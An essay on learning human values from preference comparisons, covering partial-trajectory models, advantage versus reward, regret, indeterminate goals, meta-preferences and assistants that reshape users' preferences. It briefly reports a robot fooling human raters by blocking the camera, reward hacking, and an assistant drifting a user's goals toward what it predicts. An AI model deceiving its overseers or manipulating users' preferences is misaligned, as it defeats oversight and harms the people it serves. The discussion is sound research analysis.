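### What people compare

Engineers often train machines by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which is better. A program then searches for rewards that would explain the answers, which requires an assumption about what people compare. Engineers usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to choose the higher total. Under the standard formula, if one clip's total is 2 points higher, a person chooses it about 88 per cent of the time.

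Van Roy illustrates the problem with a robot that earns a reward only when it reaches its goal. Given two clips that end before it gets there, most of us would choose the one in which the robot is getting closer. The usual assumption that people compare total rewards predicts no preference, because both clips total 0. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy therefore assume that people also count the rewards they expect after the clip ends.

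The assumption affects which goals the program records as final. Suppose one clip shows the overtime worker taking a shift and another shows her resting, and a friend says the first is better. A program that counts only the rewards within the clips must conclude that working is more rewarding in itself than resting. A program that also counts what is likely to follow can conclude that she works for the concert.

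The usual assumption is that people don't count what they expect to follow a clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people do count it, a program that makes this assumption can treat every means as an end. If each clip shows a single step, and there are enough comparisons to link all the situations, the program records each situation's value as its reward. In the story above, the assistant would then keep the worker at her shifts even if a concert were worth only 1.1 to her. With longer clips, the program would record a mixture of value and reward.

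A related mistake does less damage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) assumed that people judge how good each decision is. They describe two clips in which an agent takes two steps and loses 1 point on each. The agent makes the best moves available in the first clip, but its moves in the second leave it 4 points worse off than it could have been. Knox and colleagues expect people to prefer the first clip, even though the totals are the same.

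The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of the best action available, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. With the rewards from the earlier model, in which the worker is far-sighted and wants only music, working has an advantage of 0 and resting has an advantage of −0.4. Once she has the money, going to the concert has an advantage of 0 and keeping the money has an advantage of −1.

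Knox and colleagues found that if people judge decisions but the program assumes they add up rewards, the program learns these advantages and mistakes them for rewards. It would then record that the worker gets nothing from concerts and only hates missing them. It would still recommend the right evenings, because the advantages are her true rewards after safe shaping, with each situation's value as its potential, and this shaping doesn't change the best course of action.

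The mistake can still matter if her circumstances change. Suppose her employer stops paying for extra shifts. The program has recorded 0 for working and −0.4 for resting, so unless it learns again, it will recommend working unpaid. A program that had recorded her real rewards would recommend resting.

Small errors in the learned numbers can also cause trouble. Comparisons between clips of equal length reveal only differences, so a program can predict every answer correctly even if all its numbers are slightly too high. A machine that adds up those numbers gains a little with every step and may go round in circles forever. If the numbers are slightly too low, it may finish a task too early. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grid worlds, comparing machines that used the numbers as rewards with machines that took the action with the highest advantage. The results differed in 75 tests.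 In 73 of those, they could correctly predict which machine did better from whether a machine could gain by going in circles.

They also suggested that the training behind ChatGPT and similar systems worked well partly because it treated each reply as a separate decision. A system trained this way looks for the reply with the highest score, which is the right way to use an advantage.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) develops the idea by separating advantage from *regret*, which takes account of what the agent goes on to do. If the worker always forgets to buy a ticket, taking a shift has an advantage of 0, because the calculation assumes she will go to the concert. But its regret is 0.9, because she never gets there. A program that treats the two as the same can mistake clips of poor behaviour for ideal behaviour.

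In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) used regret to train language models. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Training models on this assumption improved their results on mathematics problems and human preference data.

Language-model developers usually train a *reward model* to score finished answers, and ignore its scores for unfinished ones. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) explicitly trained reward models to predict the final score at every point in an answer. The largest could then pick the better of two half-finished answers 89 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent after ordinary training. In an answer listing the Fibonacci numbers, the score fell sharply where 10 appeared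 instead of 8.

Nikulkov points out that such a score predicts how an answer will turn out and doesn't measure the quality of the unfinished text. If a developer gave a model the full score as a reward at every word, the model could earn more by prolonging a promising answer than by completing it. Rewarding the model for changes in the score avoids this, because the changes add up to the final score.

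Another approach asks people to compare whole attempts at a task, so they have less of the future to imagine. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with rough rewards a person has written and use such comparisons to correct them. When a comparison contradicts the rough rewards, their method tends to lower the score of the worse attempt rather than raise the score of the better one, because people often give too much credit to behaviour that turns out badly. On a set of standard tests, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning the rewards from scratch.

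We can test some of these assumptions. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that regret explained people's choices between clips better than the sum of the rewards did. But a better account of how people compare clips doesn't answer every question about their final goals. If two readings of the worker imply the same answer to every comparison, more comparisons won't help us choose between them.

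### When there may be no fact

Suppose the assistant can get the overtime worker free tickets, a raise, or some of each. The table shows how good each option is for her under two interpretations of her goals.

| Option | Money is only a means | Money is a final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free tickets | 10 | 0 |
| A raise | 0 | 10 |
| Some of each | 7 | 7 |

If there is a fact about which reading is right and the assistant is 90 per cent confident in the first, it should get her the tickets. Their expected score is 9, against 7 for some of each and 1 for the raise. The tickets remain the best choice as long as the assistant's confidence is above 70 per cent. It might also be worth finding out more, because an assistant that knew the truth for certain would always score 10, a gain of 1 point.

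Now suppose that no fact decides between the readings. The 90 per cent then can't be the probability that the first reading is correct. It might still measure something else, such as how many interpreters favour that reading, but that isn't evidence that the worker wants money only as a means. The tickets are excellent on one acceptable reading and useless on the other, while the mixed option is fairly good on both. If we count a score of 7 as good enough and 0 as not, only the mixed option is good enough on both readings.

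However, comparing scores from different readings is itself a choice. Multiplying every score in the second column by 100 doesn't change how that reading ranks the options, but it gives the raise an expected score of 100, compared with 9 for the tickets, even at 90 per cent confidence in the first reading. Judging each option by its worst score doesn't avoid the problem. If we instead add 20 to each of the original scores in the second column, the worst score for the tickets becomes 10, while the worst score for some of each is still 7.

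The table gives the best option 10 and the worst 0 on each reading. Nothing in the worker's behaviour requires this scale, though it seems fair because it treats the readings equally. If she loves money only slightly on the second reading, for example, we might think that less is at stake for her on that reading.

A machine may also mistake indeterminacy for a preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that data about people's choices can't reveal their values when they have no preference between the options. If the worker has to choose between tickets and a raise, she will pick one. A program that assumes every choice reveals a preference will then record a preference even if she has none.

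Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) found in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* that leading models systematically failed to distinguish problems with a determinate answer from problems without one. The problems came from a related area, the theory of how to combine several people's preferences, so the models might do better or worse at interpreting one person.

When the assistant can't tell whether it faces uncertainty or indeterminacy, it can compare how bad each mistake would be. If there is a fact about what the person wants, and the assistant's 90 per cent confidence is justified, it loses 2 points on average by choosing some of each. That loss may be acceptable for the sake of caution over a concert, but a doctor who is 99 per cent sure which of two treatments a patient wants shouldn't give half of each.

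### Modelling people as they want to be modelled

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner proposes that value learners stop looking for a person's one true set of values. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that when people try hard to increase a measure, it often stops tracking what they care about. Steiner's example is a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of rubbish and so teaches them to tear it into smaller pieces.

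People who apply the law to AI often assume that a person has true values and that a machine has an imperfect copy of them. Steiner objects that people are physical systems, and that several sets of values can acceptably describe the same person. On this view, even complete knowledge of someone's brain may be consistent with different conclusions about what they want.

Steiner thinks a machine should choose among these descriptions by learning how people want to be modelled. The overtime worker might want her assistant to give more weight to what she says on a calm Sunday than to what she buys on a Friday night. She might also want it to treat her as a music lover rather than as someone maximising a number. Steiner calls such wishes *meta-preferences*, preferences about our preferences and about how others should interpret them.

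A machine could then go wrong by modelling people, or settling conflicts between readings, in ways those people dislike. It could also push the world into a state where the readings no longer agree about much. Steiner thinks machines should be wary of such states and doubts that they include a wonderful future. When every reasonable reading of us implies different preferences, it may no longer make sense to talk about what we prefer.

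The proposal is circular, because a machine already has to interpret someone to learn how she wants to be interpreted. Steiner acknowledges this and considers it acceptable. That seems right if the machine starts from a sensible reading, since it can then use her objections to correct the details. But if it starts from the reversed reading, on which she hates everything she pursues, then when she asks to be treated as a music lover, it will interpret this as meaning the opposite. So the proposal still needs some normative assumptions at the start. Steiner's list of open problems includes how simple a learner's starting point can be.

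People may also want a value learner to model them falsely. A man who gambles every night may want his assistant to treat him as someone who can stop whenever he likes. His wish may show what he hopes to become, but his behaviour can still show that he is wrong about himself now. How someone wants to be modelled is a better guide when the evidence supports several interpretations equally well than when it counts against the one they prefer.

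Another objection is that the proposal removes the standard for judging it. If there is no fact about what people want, there seems to be no fact about whether a machine serves them, and then there would be no problem of how to build machines that do.

One reply is that a machine can serve someone badly on every acceptable interpretation of their goals. If the assistant empties the overtime worker's bank account and gets her banned from the concert hall, it has failed her whether she loves music, money or both. Some failures can be clear even if her final goals are not, just as some men are clearly bald even though there may be no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald.

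Steiner would also say that we can judge one reading by comparing it with others. If an assistant acts on one reading and keeps the worker at her shifts until she collapses, the result will be bad according to the other readings we find reasonable. This standard doesn't require a single true set of values, but we still need to say which readings are reasonable.

These replies answer the objection in the clear cases but not in the others. If the two readings in the table are tied, there is no fact about whether tickets or a raise would serve the worker better. An engineer can accept this and still build a useful assistant, but shouldn't claim that it has discovered what the worker really wants.

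Ties may also be less common than Steiner suggests. Tests such as closing the concert hall, together with the assumption that people mostly act on their goals, already rule out many readings. A learner that gave up on facts about final goals altogether would ignore evidence it could use.

A reader of John Wentworth's essay *My AI model delta compared to Yudkowsky* stated a view like Steiner's more strongly. The reader compared people, as a superintelligent machine would see them, to a thermostat. We can say that a thermostat wants its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at the right temperature. If it breaks, we can say that it has changed its mind or that it wants us to repair it. The reader concluded that interpreting people is partly storytelling and not only a matter of fact.

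In the same discussion, someone objected that the values people proclaim often differ from what they pursue. Another reader answered that people still use ideas about their own values to understand themselves, and that these ideas affect what they do. A machine that predicts people well would therefore probably represent those ideas, even if people don't live up to them. Telling a thermostat that it wants the whole world to be warm doesn't change its behavior, but the overtime worker may stay at home during a closure because she has come to think of herself as working only for music.

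### Asking, agreement and public assumptions

The simplest way to choose between readings is to ask the person. Van Roy uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. The genie who granted the wish could have asked, before doing much damage, whether he meant food as well. Van Roy concludes that a machine should keep learning about people's rewards while it acts, especially when a mistake would be serious.

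Asking works well when the person knows the answer and the assistant doesn't. The overtime worker can easily say whether she would take a shift on the night of a concert. She may be less reliable about whether she has a slight love of money. If nothing yet settles that question, asking may lead her to decide instead of report, so the assistant shouldn't treat her answer as a discovery about her past.

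The wording of a question also matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to compare clips in the way a learning program assumes they do. Changing only the question made people's answers fit some of the assumptions better. Training people in a particular method had a stronger effect on the original task, but for one of the methods the effect disappeared on a new task, perhaps because people were tired.

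Asking people about everything is also hard, because they would have to study long plans and can miss what matters. In one experiment that Steiner mentions, people trained a robot to pick up a ball, and it fooled them by placing its hand between the ball and the camera. Van Roy suggests that an AI system could choose between two plans and briefly explain its choice, so that a person only has to agree or disagree. This saves effort, but people may accept the system's interpretation of them too readily.

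A machine could instead act only where the readings agree. If the worker's employer has underpaid her, the assistant can claim the missing wages, because she wants the money on either reading. This avoids comparing scores between readings, and it works well when there are only a few sensible readings. But if the reversed reading is also included, the readings will disagree about almost everything and the assistant will do almost nothing.

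Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If the assistant waits for agreement while the last tickets sell out, it has in effect chosen the raise. New situations are also hard to avoid. Steiner told one reader that a trustworthy machine would avoid the strangest situations, such as ones chosen because they make our judgements go wrong. The reader agreed that such situations are a problem, but replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar because the future differs from the past, particularly if we want AI to invent new technologies. Avoidance therefore helps with extreme cases but not with ordinary novelty.

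Developers could also publish the assumptions they use to interpret people. An assistant's makers might state that it treats money as a means unless the user says otherwise, or that it gives plans made in advance more weight than late-night purchases. These assumptions could still be wrong about some users, but those users could more easily notice the mistake and object, change the setting or choose another product.

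People would still have to decide who sets the assumptions. Some researchers want machines to follow norms for their role, such as what we expect of a good assistant, instead of individual preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that these norms can also leave us with options we can't rank. It adds that a small group of experts would not represent the public and would lack democratic legitimacy. A default that users can change avoids some of this difficulty, though many people never change a default.

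A sensible assistant would probably combine these methods. It would start from published assumptions that exclude absurd readings, act freely where the remaining readings agree, and ask when they disagree about something important. If the worker's answer didn't settle the matter, the assistant could offer her some of what she wants under each reading. The result would still depend on its starting assumptions, because they determine which disagreements it notices.

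### When the learner changes the person

The assistant can also influence the worker it is interpreting. Suppose it records money as her final goal. It tells her about every extra shift, congratulates her when her savings grow, and stops mentioning concerts because it thinks she has little interest in them. A year later she has lost touch with the friends she used to go to concerts with, and she enjoys watching her balance rise. The assistant's interpretation now predicts her behavior very well, though it was wrong when the assistant adopted it.

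The assistant doesn't need to intend any of this. If its makers reward it for correct predictions or satisfied users, training may favour behaviour that makes people easier to predict or please. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that when people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to learn from. If we measure only whether people get what they say they want, we can't distinguish a system that respects them from one that has changed what they want.

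The risk is greater when someone has conflicting goals. *The self-unalignment problem* says that "what a person wants" might mean what each part of the person wants, the result of the person's own way of settling conflicts between the parts, or the best available compromise. Suppose the worker is torn between music and saving. An assistant that has to satisfy both sides could look for a good compromise, but making her stop caring about music might be easier.

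Not all influence of this kind is bad. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately changed how people answered questions, but they aimed to change only how people expressed their goals, not the goals themselves. In part of the study, the researchers knew which rewards participants were meant to use and could show them the relevant calculations. An assistant in someone's home doesn't know that person's rewards in advance. If the worker begins to give clearer answers in favour of money, the assistant may have taught her to express an old preference or given her a new one.

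Developers could tell the assistant to serve only the goals its user had when she bought it. The assistant would then gain nothing by changing her goals, but it would also keep serving her old ones after she had good reason to give them up. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. People are also sometimes glad that someone changed their preferences, as most pupils are when a music teacher changes what they enjoy.

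It matters how the change came about and whether she would accept it if she knew. The assistant could tell her that it has been showing her more shifts than concerts and ask whether she wants this to continue. Her approval would count for less if the assistant had already changed the standards she judges by. It would be more convincing if she had given it in advance, as people do when they ask for help with saving.

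Developers can also look for influence they didn't intend. They could give the assistant to a random selection of volunteers and compare how the goals of users and non-users changed. If the users came to love money and the others did not, the assistant would be a likely cause. For an individual user, they could keep the predictions the assistant made before it began giving advice and check them against what she did before that advice could affect her. Her behaviour after a year of advice can't show that the assistant's first reading of her goals was right, because the advice may have changed them.
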